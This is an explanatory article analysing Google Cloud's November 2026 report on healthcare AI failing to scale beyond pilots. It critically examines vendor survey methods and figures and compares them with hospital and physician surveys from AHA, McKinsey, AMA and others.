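# Google Cloud's November 2026 report on why healthcare AI stays in pilots

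## What the report says, and the terms needed to read it

In November 2026 Google Cloud, the division of Google that rents out computing power and AI models to other organisations, published a report on artificial intelligence in healthcare. Hospitals and health insurers have tried many AI tools, for instance to draft notes, summarise patient records or answer the phone, but they have had more trouble moving those tools from small trials to everyday use across the whole organisation. Even so, healthcare spending on AI nearly tripled from 2024 to 2025, reaching $1.4 billion, according to *Beyond the Pilot* (2026), a white paper from Qventus, a company that sells AI software to hospitals.

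Hughes (2026) covered the findings on 16 November in *Healthcare struggles to scale AI past pilot stage*, a short news item for the trade publication Healthcare Dive. Hughes reported that unpredictable costs and increased technical complexity make it hard to move from pilots to enterprise-wide adoption, and that nearly 60% of surveyed healthcare executives said they had faced integration and deployment challenges. Integration means connecting a tool to the software an organisation already runs, and deployment means making it available to staff.

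Healthcare Dive filed the item under its coverage of HLTH 2026, a health-industry conference. Pilots were a theme of that coverage. In *From pilot to platform* (2026), datelined Las Vegas and published a day later, Hughes interviewed Ritu Agarwal, a professor of information systems and health at Johns Hopkins, about how healthcare organisations can realise AI's potential. Vendors time their news to the event. Google Cloud and several partners announced new AI deployments on 16 October 2025, just before that year's HLTH (R&D World, 2025). In 2026, Google Cloud's chief executive presented a product for the same customers six days before Hughes's item appeared (Kurian, 2026, *Introducing Gemini for healthcare*).

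Hughes reports a warning from Aashima Gupta, Google Cloud's global director of healthcare strategy and solutions, that unpredictable costs and growing technical complexity threaten to prevent organisations from scaling AI. The warning fits what Gupta said earlier in the year in TechRadar's *Humans will do high-touch, empathetic, clinical judgment-type work* (2026), an interview at Google Cloud's annual conference. There, Gupta treated AI adoption as settled and how to implement it as the open question.

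The 60% figure doesn't measure how serious the challenges were, because an executive could report a deployment challenge whether a project ran two weeks late or collapsed. It also combines integration and deployment, so it doesn't separate executives who had trouble connecting a tool from those who had trouble getting people to use it. The figure comes only from the November report. Google Cloud (2025) surveyed 605 leaders in healthcare and life sciences, and Google Cloud's *From tokenmaxxing to ROI* (2026) covers 2,403 executives from all industries, but neither sample can be substituted for the November report's.

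### The organisations, the software and the bill

Most of the buyers are health systems, which run hospitals and clinics under one management, or payers, which are the health insurers and public programmes that pay for care. Some companies are both, such as Highmark Health in Pittsburgh, a Google Cloud customer that owns a health insurer and a hospital network.

Prior authorization is the approval that a payer must give before a patient can have certain scans, drugs or operations. While the patient waits, hospital staff collect evidence from the patient's record and send it to the payer, where staff check it against the coverage rules. The work is repetitive and consists mostly of reading and writing, so it is an obvious candidate for AI.

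The evidence is in the electronic health record (EHR), the software that holds patients' records and that clinicians use to order tests, document visits and bill. A tool has little to work with if it cannot read from the EHR, and clinicians have to copy and paste if it cannot write to it. The information in the EHR also isn't easy to find. *Helping healthcare move from data to agentic action* (Gupta, 2026) suggests that the industry may only have exchanged its paper files for "a mountain of data" that people find harder to search.

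Google Cloud's proposed solution to that problem is the AI agent, an AI system that carries out a task in several steps and calls other software as it goes. To obtain a prior authorization, an agent might look up the payer's rule for the scan, search the EHR for notes showing that the patient meets it, fill in the form, send it and check back for the answer. A plain chatbot would only explain these steps, and staff would still have to carry them out. R&D World reported that IKS Health, one of the companies in the October 2025 announcements, built a prior-authorization platform from several such agents.

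Language models, the kind of AI behind these tools, process text in pieces called tokens, each about three quarters of an English word. A patient file of 6,000 words is about 8,000 tokens. Companies that run the models often charge by the token for both input and output. An agent reads and writes at every step and may read the same file more than once, so a single request can use several times as many tokens as the file contains. This is one plausible reason the costs are unpredictable.

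### One tool, from trial to full use

Hackensack Meridian Health, New Jersey's largest not-for-profit health network, has taken an AI tool from pilot to use at scale. In April 2025, Axios (2025) reported that Hackensack was using Google's AI to summarise documents, automate call-centre work and provide agents for nurses. By October, R&D World listed Hackensack's clinical-note summarisation among the new production deployments and described it as running at scale.

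A tool of this kind reads the notes from a patient's earlier visits and writes a short summary for the clinician about to see that patient. The following example uses invented numbers for an imaginary health system with 3,000 clinicians to show what happens to the tool over time.

A pilot is a trial with few users, a limited period and usually its own budget. For example, forty doctors in one cardiology department might use AI summaries of patient notes for three months. They volunteered, so they tolerate faults. All the notes come from one speciality, and the developers have had time to study how cardiologists write. An innovation fund pays, or the vendor provides the software free in the hope of a contract. When a summary is wrong, the doctor messages the project lead, who reaches the vendor's engineers by phone the same afternoon. The doctors still read the full notes, because the trial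 is meant to test whether they need to.

If the cardiologists decide to keep the tool, it is then in production, which means routine use in real work, even though it still has only forty users. Unlike the trial, routine use has no end date, so the cost moves to an operating budget, where it competes with nurses' pay and a new scanner. The project lead returns to other work, and the IT help desk takes over support, including at night. After some weeks of good summaries, the doctors stop reading the full notes. An omitted drug allergy, which the team would have logged as an error during the trial, can now injure a patient. The health system and the vendor need to agree beforehand on who is responsible for such an injury, which also matters to the doctor who relied on the summary.

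Gupta named guardrails around agency, role-based access and auditability as the foundation for deploying agents, in an interview with the technology broadcaster theCUBE (2026) at HIMSS, another health-technology conference. For the imaginary summariser, a limit on agency would let it read the record but not change it. Role-based access would stop a receptionist from using it to see psychiatric notes. Auditability would let the hospital work out, a year later, which notes went into each summary.

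Scaling means extending the tool from the pilot to most of the staff, sites or cases it could serve, and "enterprise-wide adoption" means extending it to essentially all of them. Going from 40 clinicians to 3,000 multiplies the token bill by 75 if the new users behave like the old ones, but they probably won't. Some will summarise every patient's file and some none, and an oncologist's patients may have far longer files than a cardiologist's. The tool must now handle children's notes and scanned faxes, and perhaps a second EHR at a hospital the health system bought last year. Most of the new users didn't volunteer, and they need training. The bill is also now large enough for the finance director to ask for a forecast.

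How far a tool has scaled depends on whether one counts all employees, only those who could use it, or the cases it handles. By April 2025, Axios reported, Highmark had rolled out tools built on Google's Vertex AI platform to roughly 14,000 of its 40,000 employees, with agents for call centres, prior authorizations and drafting notes from patient visits. That is 35% of the workforce, which is well beyond a pilot but far from the whole company. Some of the other 26,000 may have no use for the tools in their work, so the share among employees who could use them may be higher. The technology-services firm TEKsystems built a telephone assistant on Google Cloud's platform that now handles 80% of inbound patient calls, according to theCUBE, but an organisation could reach that share with hardly any of its employees using AI.

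### Three claims in one headline

The headline on Hughes's item, "Healthcare struggles to scale AI past pilot stage", implies three claims that need different evidence: that few pilots scale, that cost and complexity are the reasons, and that scaling would be worthwhile.

Other counts also suggest that few pilots scale. Bain & Company's *The Healthcare AI Adoption Index* found that only 30% of completed proofs of concept (small projects to show that a tool can work) had made it into production. The share was 35% among organisations that provide care and 24% among drug companies. According to Qventus, most health systems remain between piloting and full deployment. The lowest figure comes from Missouri Rural Health Information Center's *Closing the Gap Between AI Pilots and Payoff* (2026), which summarises a survey and interviews with more than 60 technology leaders and reports that only 4%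 of health systems have scaled AI with measurable outcomes. The 30% and the 4% are compatible because Bain & Company counted projects that went into routine use, however small, while the 4% refers to whole organisations that could also show results.

Hospitals run pilots partly to find out which tools to drop, so a low share of pilots going on to full use is not in itself a failure.

To blame cost and complexity, we would need to know that organisations whose pilots stalled met these difficulties more often than organisations whose tools spread. The reverse could easily be true, because a hospital that goes live at twelve sites has twelve chances of an integration problem, while one that never tries to connect its tool to the EHR has none. Suppose that, of 100 executives, 40 have scaled a tool and 60 have not. If 36 of the 40 and 24 of the 60 report integration challenges, the survey total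 is 60%, but the rate is 90% among those who scaled and 40% among those who did not.

Executives in other surveys also put other obstacles first. More than half of Bain & Company's respondents ranked security concerns highest, and a lack of in-house AI expertise came second. Bain produced the study with Bessemer Venture Partners and Amazon Web Services, and an earlier Healthcare Dive item about it added trouble with data and the cost of integration. These findings give Google Cloud's two obstacles some support, but not as the leading ones. Pilots may also stall because the tool did not help enough for anyone to want to pay for it, an explanation that an executive who championed the pilot has little reason to offer.

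People who sell these tools tend to assume that scaling them would be worthwhile. Qventus describes full deployment as the stage at which health systems can finally generate a measurable return, which nearly makes the benefit part of the definition. Gupta made a larger promise in PYMNTS's *Google Exec Sees New Era of Growth for AI and Healthcare*: "When clinicians are supported, patient outcomes improve naturally." That may be true, but checking it requires data on patients, which a survey of executives cannot provide.

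The available financial figures come from individual customers. Parker (2026), in *How AI ROI Leaders prioritize investments for real business outcomes*, credits Sidekick, an AI assistant at Highmark, with $27.9 million in value in 2025 from automating research protocols and helping internal teams search for information. Return on investment is the gain minus the cost, divided by the cost. Parker doesn't give Sidekick's cost. If it cost $10 million to build and run that year, the return was 179%. At $25 million the return was about 12%, and at $30 million Highmark lost money. A health system can't estimate this return before committing to a tool unless it can predict the tool's cost at full scale.

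## What Google Cloud's surveys measure

Since 2024, Google Cloud has worked with National Research Group, a market-research company, to survey executives every year about the returns they get from AI. In 2024 and 2025, it also published separate reports on healthcare and life sciences, which includes companies that develop drugs. In both healthcare reports, nearly three quarters of the executives said they were already seeing a return. In November 2026, nearly 60% of respondents reported integration and deployment challenges. Much of the apparent conflict between these results comes from who answered and what Google Cloud asked them.

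### How answers become a headline

The 2024 healthcare report was a companion to a larger survey of all industries, Google Cloud's *The ROI of Gen AI* (2024). For that survey, 2,508 senior business leaders filled in a 14-minute online questionnaire between February and April 2024. All worked at organisations with more than 100 employees and over $10 million in annual revenue. They also had to be at least interested in using generative AI, so a hospital executive who had looked into it and decided against it could not take part.

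Google Cloud then narrowed the group again by calculating its percentages from only the 1,539 leaders whose organisations already had generative AI in production, leaving out the other 969. In a note on limitations, it acknowledges that the findings "cannot be generalized to the overall market" or to organisations at earlier stages of adoption. Organisations with only stalled pilots are at an earlier stage.

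The same narrowing affects the healthcare figures. Google Cloud's *Gen AI and business performance*, the download page for the 2024 healthcare report, gives a sample of 305 leaders, 62% of whom (about 190) had generative AI in production. It also states that 80% of healthcare and life sciences organisations get from an idea to production within six months, and that 74% of executives with generative AI in production see a return on at least one use. Both percentages are shares of the 190. As shares of all 305, they would be about 50% and 46%, because the other 115 had nothing in production to report on.

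Even among the 190, the six-month figure leaves out projects that never reached production, because they have no launch time to include in the average. An organisation could abandon nine pilots, launch the tenth in four months and still count as fast.

The wording of the question matters as much as the sample. To measure returns, Google Cloud asked executives when they "expect gen AI to deliver ROI" in each of several areas of their business, and one possible answer was that they were seeing it now. Executives didn't have to enter a gain or a cost, so one might have chosen that answer after reading an audited analysis and another because the staff seemed pleased.

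Finally, Google Cloud's headline figure counts organisations with a return in any one area, so it would include one that saved time on emails but got nothing from its clinical tools. In *The ROI of AI in healthcare and life sciences* (2025), 73% of executives reported a return in at least one area, but the share was 42% for individual productivity (emails, documents and meetings), 35% for patient experience and field service, and 31% for sales and marketing.

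### Two healthcare reports, but no trend

The 2025 healthcare report covers 605 leaders, 390 in healthcare and 215 in life sciences. Only 241 were in the United States. Google Cloud also tightened the entry requirement for that year's survey of all industries. Campus Technology's *Google Cloud Study Suggests Early Agentic AI Adopters See Better ROI* (2025) reprints the method statement, which limits the 3,466 respondents to enterprises "with generative AI deployment within their organizations". Leaders who were merely interested in generative AI could answer the 2024 survey, though its statistics excluded them, but they could not answer the 2025 one. The healthcare report likewise limits its statistics to users of generative AI in production unless otherwise noted.

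The report's best-known figure is that 44% of executives have AI agents in production, but this is a share of those already using generative AI. It doesn't show a fall from the 62% in 2024, which is the share of interested leaders who had any generative AI in production. If 62% of interested organisations used generative AI and 44% of those had agents, about 27% of interested organisations would have agents in production. This calculation mixes two years and two samples, so it only illustrates how much the denominator matters.

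The speed figures can be misread in a similar way. The 45% in the 2025 report covers only organisations that took between three and six months. It is comparable to the 2024 figure for the same bracket, which was 43%, and not to the 2024 headline of 80% within six months.

It's also unclear what the executives counted as an agent. The survey defined one fairly strictly, as a system that can independently plan, reason and perform tasks, but in the same report Google Cloud describes a range of implementations that starts with question-answering chatbots. Many executives seem to have taken the broader view. About 42% of the healthcare executives had agents (164 of 390), and 34% said their organisations had launched more than ten, so roughly four in five of those with any agents had more than ten. That share is less surprising if they counted appointment chatbots than if each agent could handle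 a prior authorization from start to finish.

For some questions Google Cloud did compare the two years on the same basis, using the 190 users from 2024 and the 605 from 2025. The share of executives reporting a benefit fell in every area that appeared in both surveys:

| Area where generative AI had a meaningful impact | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Productivity | 74% | 72% |
| Patient experience | 66% | 61% |
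| Business growth | 58% | 52% |
| Security | 54% | 46% |

Google Cloud suggests that organisations made the easy gains first and have since moved on to harder projects. That is plausible, but the differences between the two surveys may not reflect a real change. Even if both samples were random, chance alone could produce a gap of up to about eight percentage points between groups of 190 and 605 people, and only the security figure differs by that much. The sample's make-up also changed, since Google Cloud added life sciences respondents in September 2025, three months after the main fieldwork ended.

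Press coverage made the two years harder to tell apart. In *AI agents move into clinical trials and hospital workflows*, an R&D World article on the October 2025 announcements, Buntz (2025) noted that Google Cloud had timed them to the release of its second annual healthcare report, but then gave the first report's figures: 305 leaders, 62% in production and 80% within six months. Buntz also cited "a separate cross-industry study", in which 52% of enterprises had agents in production and 39% had more than ten. Campus Technology reports the same figures from Google Cloud's own 2025 survey, so both sets of figures came from Google Cloud. Google Cloud also used the 605 healthcare answers as part of the basis for its *AI agent trends 2026*.

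The coverage was also more positive than the data. PYMNTS's *Google Cloud Report Says Generative AI Is Delivering Real Returns In Healthcare* listed patient experience among the areas where the return was becoming evident, but Google Cloud wrote in the report that organisations were "now struggling to enhance the patient experience with gen AI".

Google Cloud's message in 2025 was that AI produces a return, and in November 2026 it was that costs and complexity hinder scaling. This change doesn't show that healthcare AI went wrong in between. An executive can report a return because of one successful use and a challenge because of one difficult project. A large health system will usually have both, so the same executive could have given both answers on the same day.

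### The 2026 survey of all industries

In 2026 Google Cloud changed its main measure of success. For *From tokenmaxxing to ROI*, it asked 2,403 executives from all industries how their overall financial returns from AI compared with 12 months earlier. Of these, 26% reported accelerating returns, 58% reported steadily increasing returns, and fewer than 1% reported a decline. The remaining 16% were in a combined category of inconsistent returns, plateauing returns and "too early to tell".

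These answers give the direction of returns but not their size. A hospital that lost $5 million on AI last year and $2 million this year could truthfully report a steady increase. The 16% probably includes organisations whose pilots have stalled, along with those that launched their first tool last month and those whose mature tools have stopped improving. This is the most important group in the survey for studying stalled pilots, but there is no way to separate the stalled organisations from the others.

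Parker, the Google Cloud vice president who presented the results in July 2026, added the 26% of executives with accelerating returns to the 58% and wrote that 84% of executives were seeing increasing returns. Parker then described the 26% as a share of that 84%, but it is a share of everyone who answered. Executives with accelerating returns make up about 31% of the 84%.

It is also unclear how many executives knew their financial returns. When Google Cloud asked how their organisations mainly measure success with AI, only 21% chose direct financial outcomes, while 36% chose improvements in operational performance, such as faster work. These improvements don't always lead to financial returns. If a tool saves each nurse ten minutes a day but the hospital employs the same number of nurses and treats the same number of patients, its accounts won't improve.

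The survey's lead finding is that 86% of executives agree that AI drives cost-efficient growth. They were agreeing that AI had enabled them to "scale revenue or output without proportional increases in operating costs". This is easy to agree with because growth in either revenue or output is enough, and a clinic that sees 10% more patients while its costs rise by 9% meets the condition. People also tend to agree with statements they are given in surveys, which is why survey designers often prefer questions with balanced alternatives. Another headline figure, that agents contribute to cost savings and revenue for 94% of respondents, includes everyone who rated the contribution as minor.

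One question was directly about moving from pilots to production. Google Cloud asked which capabilities or decisions had "most enabled your organization to successfully scale AI initiatives" and deliver measurable value. Because the question presupposes success, an executive whose pilots had all stalled could only skip it or pick something that had helped a little. Google Cloud reports 2,001 answers, 402 fewer than for most other questions, and some of the missing executives may have had no success to explain. The results list what successful organisations credit for their success, but stalled organisations may have had the same things in place.

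### How 83% came to need upgrades

Google Cloud's *State of infrastructure in the agentic AI era* (2026) uses a different survey, which the research firm GBK Collective completed in January 2026. It covers 1,402 senior IT decision makers in 12 countries. Most of their companies had at least 1,000 employees, although the minimum was 500 in Asia Pacific and Latin America, so a small rural hospital would not qualify. Respondents had to be familiar with generative AI, consider AI important to their organisation's future, and already run a generative AI workload or plan to run one within 12 months.

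Google Cloud reports that 93% of these decision makers recognise the value of AI and use it in their organisations. This finding is nearly circular, because the survey had already excluded people who saw no value in AI.

The report's most prominent figure is that 83% of organisations need infrastructure upgrades to support production-grade AI agents. Infrastructure here means the computers, networks, databases and connecting software on which the agents run. The respondents chose between five descriptions of how well prepared they were:

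| Current infrastructure | Share |
|---|---|
| Needs fundamental upgrades | 12% |
| Needs major upgrades to particular core systems | 29% |
| Needs minor integration work and tuning | 27% |
| Can support first pilot agents with minimal effort | 16% |
| Inspires full confidence for critical agents in production | 17% |

The shares add up to 101% because of rounding. Google Cloud arrived at 83% by counting everyone who did not choose the last answer. Only 41% (the 12% and the 29%) described their needs as fundamental or major. Another 27% needed minor work, which many IT departments would call maintenance. The other 16% said they could already support pilot agents and did not mention upgrades.

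Google Cloud's claim is partly defensible because it is about production, and respondents who said they could support a pilot did not say the same systems could run agents across the whole organisation. Some of the 16% would probably need upgrades for that. But respondents were counted in the 83% unless they declared full confidence in running mission-critical agents, which a cautious head of IT might hesitate to do about any system. The same answers would support the headline that about 60% of organisations need at most minor work.

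The figure is even weaker as evidence about healthcare, because the survey wasn't limited to hospitals or insurers. Hospitals may well be worse off than the average company in the sample because some of their software is old, but showing that would require evidence from hospitals.

### What executives can know about causes

Google Cloud's 2025 healthcare respondents were chief executives, finance and technology chiefs, heads of innovation and people in similar roles. Executives know whether their organisation bought a tool, whether the budget went up, and which problems were reported to them, but they are less well placed to know why a project stalled. Their view may also differ from that of the people who use the tools. The Digital Medicine Society's *3 Key Insights for the 2026 Health AI Horizon* draws on a survey of 2,041 people in 90 countries, which the society ran with Google for Health.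 Only 13% of respondents were executives or administrators, 29% were clinicians, and confidence differed between roles.

Google Cloud's reports often base advice on correlations. One page of the 2025 healthcare report is titled "ROI needs C-suite sponsorship", where C-suite means the most senior executives. In the survey, 80% of the 170 executives with comprehensive sponsorship reported a return, against 70% of the 435 without it. That gap is probably too large to be chance, but a return doesn't require comprehensive sponsorship, since 70% reported one without it. Senior executives may also be quicker to sponsor projects that are already going well, in which case the return came first. The respondents were themselves senior executives, answering questions about the importance of their own role.

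The 2026 advice has the same problem. Google Cloud calls the 26% with accelerating returns "AI ROI Leaders" and recommends three of their habits to everyone else. One is comprehensive, ongoing AI training, which 38% of the leaders and 18% of the others provide. Because the others are a much larger group, that is roughly 240 leaders and 320 others. Most organisations that provided this training were therefore not leaders, although they were more likely than average to be. Another habit is embedding AI in core business processes, which is close to a description of having scaled, so recommending it does little to help an organisation with stalled pilots.

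Google Cloud has also singled out a different group of heavy adopters each year. In 2024 its "Gen AI Leaders" were organisations with at least four uses in production that had put more than 15% of their operating expenses into generative AI. For a health system with annual expenses of $1 billion, that would be over $150 million, more than a tenth of Qventus's $1.4 billion figure for all healthcare spending on AI in 2025. Some of the executives who reported spending this much were probably guessing. In 2025, according to Campus Technology, the group was "agentic AI early adopters", who had embedded several agents in their operations and were giving at least half of their future AI budgets to agents. Among them, 88% saw a return on at least one use, compared with 74% of all respondents. In both years Google Cloud selected the heaviest buyers and found that they were more satisfied. Their spending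 may have produced the returns, but organisations also spend more after seeing early returns, and executives who have committed that much money have a reason to report that it was well spent.

To separate these explanations, a researcher would need to follow the same organisations over time and record their sponsorship, training and spending before knowing the results. Even just including organisations that gave up would help.

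### Google Cloud's interest in the answers

Google Cloud's 2026 returns report ends with a "Contact sales" button, and its infrastructure report ends with an invitation to build "agent-ready infrastructure". Its earlier healthcare research had a similar slant. Google Cloud (2024), a study with The Harris Poll on the administrative burden on American healthcare workers, has the phrase "how generative AI can help" in its title.

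Other vendors do much the same. Imprivata sells software that controls who can log in to hospital systems. Pennic (2026), in *Imprivata Report Reveals 72% of Healthcare Organizations Run Unapproved AI*, relayed the company's conclusion that autonomous agents require "identity-led governance", which is roughly what Imprivata offers. Hughes (2026), in *Healthcare’s agentic AI boom is outpacing governance*, covered the report together with a warning from an Imprivata executive. Hughes's item on Google Cloud two months later also combined a vendor's report with a warning from one of its executives.

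An interest of this kind influences which questions a vendor asks and which results it puts on the first page, but it doesn't make the answers false. Parker mentions an analysis of roughly 300,000 data points from the 2026 survey, or about 125 per executive, while the published report gives the wording of 13 questions. Even if some of those questions had several answers each, Google Cloud had room to choose which results to publish.

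Google Cloud's commercial interest shows in how it interprets the list of what enabled scaling. Improved security and compliance came first, at 46%. Google Cloud comments beside the list that unified enterprise platforms, which it sells, often meet "these needs inherently" and also control costs. That may be true, but the executives surveyed put standardised tools and platform consolidation last of the ten items, at 36%.

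Google Cloud hired outside firms to run the surveys and published the wording of many questions and the number of people who answered them. Readers need those details to analyse the 83% figure. It also published results that were unfavourable to it, such as the falling benefits in healthcare. The November 2026 warning about unpredictable costs goes partly against its commercial interests too, because those costs include Google Cloud's own charges. But it also sells ways to control them.

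Google Cloud reached 2,403 executives in one survey, which few hospitals or university researchers could do. Its staff also talk to buyers every day and will have heard about failed integrations and unexpected bills from many organisations that would never describe them in public. Because it bills by usage, Google Cloud can also see which customers' projects keep growing after the first few months and which fall out of use. Aggregated billing data would be better evidence on stalled pilots than executives' recollections.

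## How far healthcare AI has spread by other counts

The nearest thing to a national count of AI in American hospitals is an annual survey on information technology by the American Hospital Association (AHA), the hospitals' trade body. The AHA sends the survey to hospital chief executives, to be filled in by whoever knows the hospital's systems best. Richwine, Everson and Nong (2026), in *Generative AI adoption is more widespread than predictive AI at US hospitals*, analysed the answers that 2,203 hospitals gave between April and October 2025. They found that 81% of hospitals used some form of AI. Generative AI, which writes text or produces images, was used by 77%, and predictive AI, which estimates risks such as a patient's chance of developing sepsis, by 69%.

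This count is much more reliable than the vendors' surveys because hospitals didn't need any interest in AI to take part, 55% of them replied, and the researchers weighted the answers to correct for the kinds of hospital that replied less often. Hospitals with any AI selected an average of about nine of the sixteen listed uses, and 30% of all hospitals used AI to write prior authorizations.

But the form offered only four answers about each type of AI: yes; no, but planning to within a year; no, with no such plans; and don't know. A hospital would tick "yes" whether forty cardiologists were trying out a summariser or every clinician used it. The 81% therefore doesn't measure how many hospitals have got beyond pilots.

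Hospitals' use of generative AI integrated with the EHR nearly doubled in a year, from 31.5% in 2024 to 61% in 2025. *Uptake of Generative AI Integrated With Electronic Health Records in US Hospitals* (Everson, Nong and Richwine, 2025), which reported the 2024 figure, also found that another 24.7% of hospitals planned to start within a year. If every hospital had kept to its plan, use would have reached 56%, about five percentage points below the actual figure. Richwine and colleagues call the 77% more than double the 2024 rate and far above what hospitals had planned. It is 21 points above the planned level, but it includes generative AI that isn't integrated with the EHR, which the 2024 question didn't cover.

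Use of predictive AI seems to have fallen, from about 68% of hospitals with predictive models integrated with their EHR in 2024 to 57% in 2025. It's unlikely that one in ten hospitals switched its models off. In 2025, AHA asked separately about AI outside the EHR, and some hospitals probably reported their models there instead. If a change in the questionnaire can shift a result by ten points, small differences between years mean little. AHA (2026) has kept AI adoption and use in this year's questionnaire, so another count should follow.

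AHA did ask about pilots in a different questionnaire, its general annual survey for 2024. Hospitals could answer that they were exploring AI, piloting or testing it, or expanding it, or that they had fully integrated it. *Private equity ownership and artificial intelligence adoption by hospitals* (Friebel, Arnold and colleagues, 2026) counted hospitals as adopters only if they had fully integrated AI in at least one area of clinical or operational work. By that definition, 749 of the 2,290 hospitals that answered, or 33%, had adopted AI. For operational work alone, such as billing, staffing and supplies, the share was 13%.

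In the same year, about 76% of hospitals in the information technology survey used predictive AI. The two samples differ, but many hospitals evidently used AI without having fully integrated it anywhere. Some were running pilots, but others were already expanding a tool, so the 33% figure undercounts the hospitals that had moved past pilots.

### Size, money and ownership

Everson and colleagues broke down the 2024 answers by type of hospital:

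| Type of hospital | Used generative AI in the EHR | Planned to within a year | Later, never or don't know |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large (400 beds or more) | 42% | 33% | 25% |
| Small (under 100 beds) | 27% | 19% | 54% |
| Part of a health system | 39% | 29% | 32% |
| Independent | 16% | 15% | 69% |
| Urban | 36% | 29% | 36% |
| Rural | 25% | 18% | 56% |
| Top fifth by operating margin | 35% | 39% | 26% |
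| All others by operating margin | 31% | 21% | 48% |

In 2024, the hospitals with the highest operating margins (the share of revenue left after running costs) were barely ahead in using generative AI but far ahead in planning to use it. Richwine and colleagues estimate that a year later these hospitals were 11 percentage points more likely to use it than otherwise similar hospitals.

Many small hospitals are also rural and independent, so the rows of the table overlap. Richwine and colleagues estimated the effect of each characteristic by comparing hospitals that were alike in the others. Hospitals in a health system were 16 percentage points more likely to use generative AI, and those with an EHR from Epic, the market leader, were 20 points more likely. Large hospitals were nine points more likely. Rural or urban location made no significant difference. Rural hospitals seem to lag because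 they are small, are independent or use a different EHR.

Health systems' lead in adoption may be partly due to how adoption was counted. As Everson and colleagues describe it, the 2024 question was whether "their hospital or health system" used generative AI, so a 20-bed hospital could answer yes because its parent company used a tool somewhere else. One purchase by a system with thirty hospitals could then be counted as thirty adoptions.

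A yes-or-no count also doesn't show how much AI each hospital has. Liu (2026), in *Telehealth Scale and Artificial Intelligence Adoption Tiers Across Clinical and Operational Domains*, scored 6,173 hospitals on their reported clinical uses of AI in 2024. Similar shares of rural and urban hospitals reported some clinical AI (45% and 44%), but only 9% of rural hospitals were in the high-scoring group, compared with 22% of urban ones. Liu counted hospitals that left the questions blank as having no AI, so the true shares with some AI are probably higher for both rural and urban hospitals.

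Larger organisations are also ahead outside healthcare. *The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and Chui, 2026), the consulting firm McKinsey's yearly survey of all industries, was published in August 2026. It reported that 40% of respondents from organisations with over $1 billion in annual revenue were scaling AI agents, up from 27% a year earlier. Among smaller organisations the share stayed at 22%. An organisation counted if it was scaling agents in just one business function, and some had probably done so only in software development. For AI of any kind, 44% of respondents said their organisation was scaling it across the enterprise. If most organisations in the economy haven't reached that point, healthcare's trouble with pilots may be less specific to healthcare than the headline suggests.

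About 20% of these respondents said that operating costs, including tokens, had limited their use of AI. This gives some independent support to Google Cloud's warning, though most respondents didn't report the problem.

Hospitals report cost problems much more often. In Friebel and colleagues' data, adjusted for size, location and other characteristics, 77% of not-for-profit hospitals reported cost and resource challenges with AI, and 67% reported challenges integrating data. The share reporting cost challenges was 54% among hospitals owned by private equity firms, which buy companies to resell them, and 57% among other for-profit hospitals.

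The hospitals that reported cost challenges most often did not have the least AI, as they would if cost were what kept it from spreading. Not-for-profit and private-equity hospitals had fully integrated AI at similar rates (32% and 33%), despite a 23-point gap in how often they reported cost challenges. Other for-profit hospitals reported cost challenges no more often than private-equity ones, but only 9% had fully integrated AI.

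These comparisons are between groups, so they can't show how cost affected any particular hospital, and only 70 private-equity hospitals and 105 other for-profit hospitals answered the AI questions. The results are consistent with the idea that organisations may run into many of these challenges because they are further along in adopting AI.

### Surveys of healthcare leaders

In McKinsey's survey of American healthcare leaders, 50% said in the fourth quarter of 2025 that their organisations had implemented generative AI, compared with 47% a year earlier and 25% the year before that. Adoption seems to have levelled off by this measure, though hospitals' use of generative AI in the EHR nearly doubled over the same period by the AHA's count.

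Chance could explain much of the difference. McKinsey surveyed 150 leaders in late 2024, and the margin of error between two samples of that size is about 11 points, enough to hide a real rise. The respondents also included insurers, fewer than half of which had implemented generative AI, and companies that supply services and technology to healthcare, 64% of which had.

The 50% also includes only organizations that had "implemented" generative AI. According to EMARKETER's *GenAI adoption reaches 50% of US healthcare orgs*, another 37% were pursuing proofs of concept, 8% expected to start one within a year, and 5% were waiting to see how others got on. Many of the 37% could truthfully have told AHA that they were using generative AI. Adding them to the 50% gives 87%, close to AHA's result for hospitals.

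Among McKinsey's respondents, 19% reported that they had implemented AI agents and 51% reported proofs of concept. If all of the 19% were among the half with generative AI, then 38% of generative AI users had agents, which is fairly close to the 44% in Google Cloud's 2025 healthcare report. Integration was the top barrier to scaling in McKinsey's survey, followed by risk and safety at 43%. These answers support the part of Google Cloud's warning about complexity, although they too are the opinions of executives, collected by a firm that advises on such projects.

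The highest adoption figure comes from one of the smallest samples. In August 2026, the Center for Connected Medicine (CCM), part of the Pittsburgh health system UPMC, and KLAS Research, which rates health software, reported that 93% of health systems had deployed AI from outside suppliers. UPMC announced the results in *AI Adoption by Health Systems is Outpacing Governance, Infrastructure and Strategy* (2026). The sample was 27 health systems according to Pennic (2026), in *CCM and KLAS Research Report*, but 25 executives according to Healthcare Innovation's *Survey*. Both may be right, for different questions, because 93% matches 25 out of 27, while the 36% who had deployed AI for billing and coding matches nine out of 25 but no whole number out of 27.

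Even if the 27 health systems had been a random sample, the true share could lie between about 76% and 99%. A health system with only one tool counted towards the 93%. The shares for particular kinds of tool were far lower, with documentation the most common at 52%. The two organisations were mainly concerned with how health systems test and govern what they have bought.

The consulting firm Guidehouse's *2026 Healthcare AI Trends Report* (2026) uses a survey of 50 healthcare leaders that the health-technology association HIMSS carried out among its members in summer 2025. Of those leaders, 78% said their organisations were engaged in AI projects. This is the loosest measure of adoption so far, because a project can be a pilot or something at an earlier stage. Only 52% (26 people) felt operationally ready, which Guidehouse put down to "execution paralysis". How ready they felt may not match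 how many AI tools their organisations had in use.

Adoption figures can be much higher when surveys count plans and exploration as well as use. *U.S. Hospitals Race to Adapt as Generative AI Takes Hold* (Garewal, 2026) cites a survey of 120 health systems by the research firm Eliciting Insights, in which 75% had implemented or planned to implement at least one AI tool and half ran three or more. Garewal also cites two surveys on generative AI in billing and payment work. In the earlier one, 80% of health systems were exploring, piloting or implementing it. In the later one, 37% were using it, as were 48% of large systems.

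At the other extreme, Qventus found that 4% of the health systems it surveyed, or two or three respondents, had scaled AI with measurable outcomes.

### Counting doctors and firms

Doctors can use AI without their employer having run a pilot or bought anything. The American Medical Association surveyed 1,692 physicians in January and February 2026 and asked which of 17 AI uses they currently had in their practice. AMA's *2026 Physician Survey on Augmented Intelligence* (2026) reports in its summary that over 80% of doctors use AI professionally, and Garewal's article repeats the figure as 81%. But the 81% combines the 72% who picked at least one use with the 9% who weren't sure which AI uses their practice offered. The remaining 19% reported none. The rise is still large, since only 38% reported any use in 2023.

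The most common use, at 39%, was summarising medical research and standards of care, which a doctor can do with a public chatbot. The AMA says it didn't verify whether organisations had deployed the tools.

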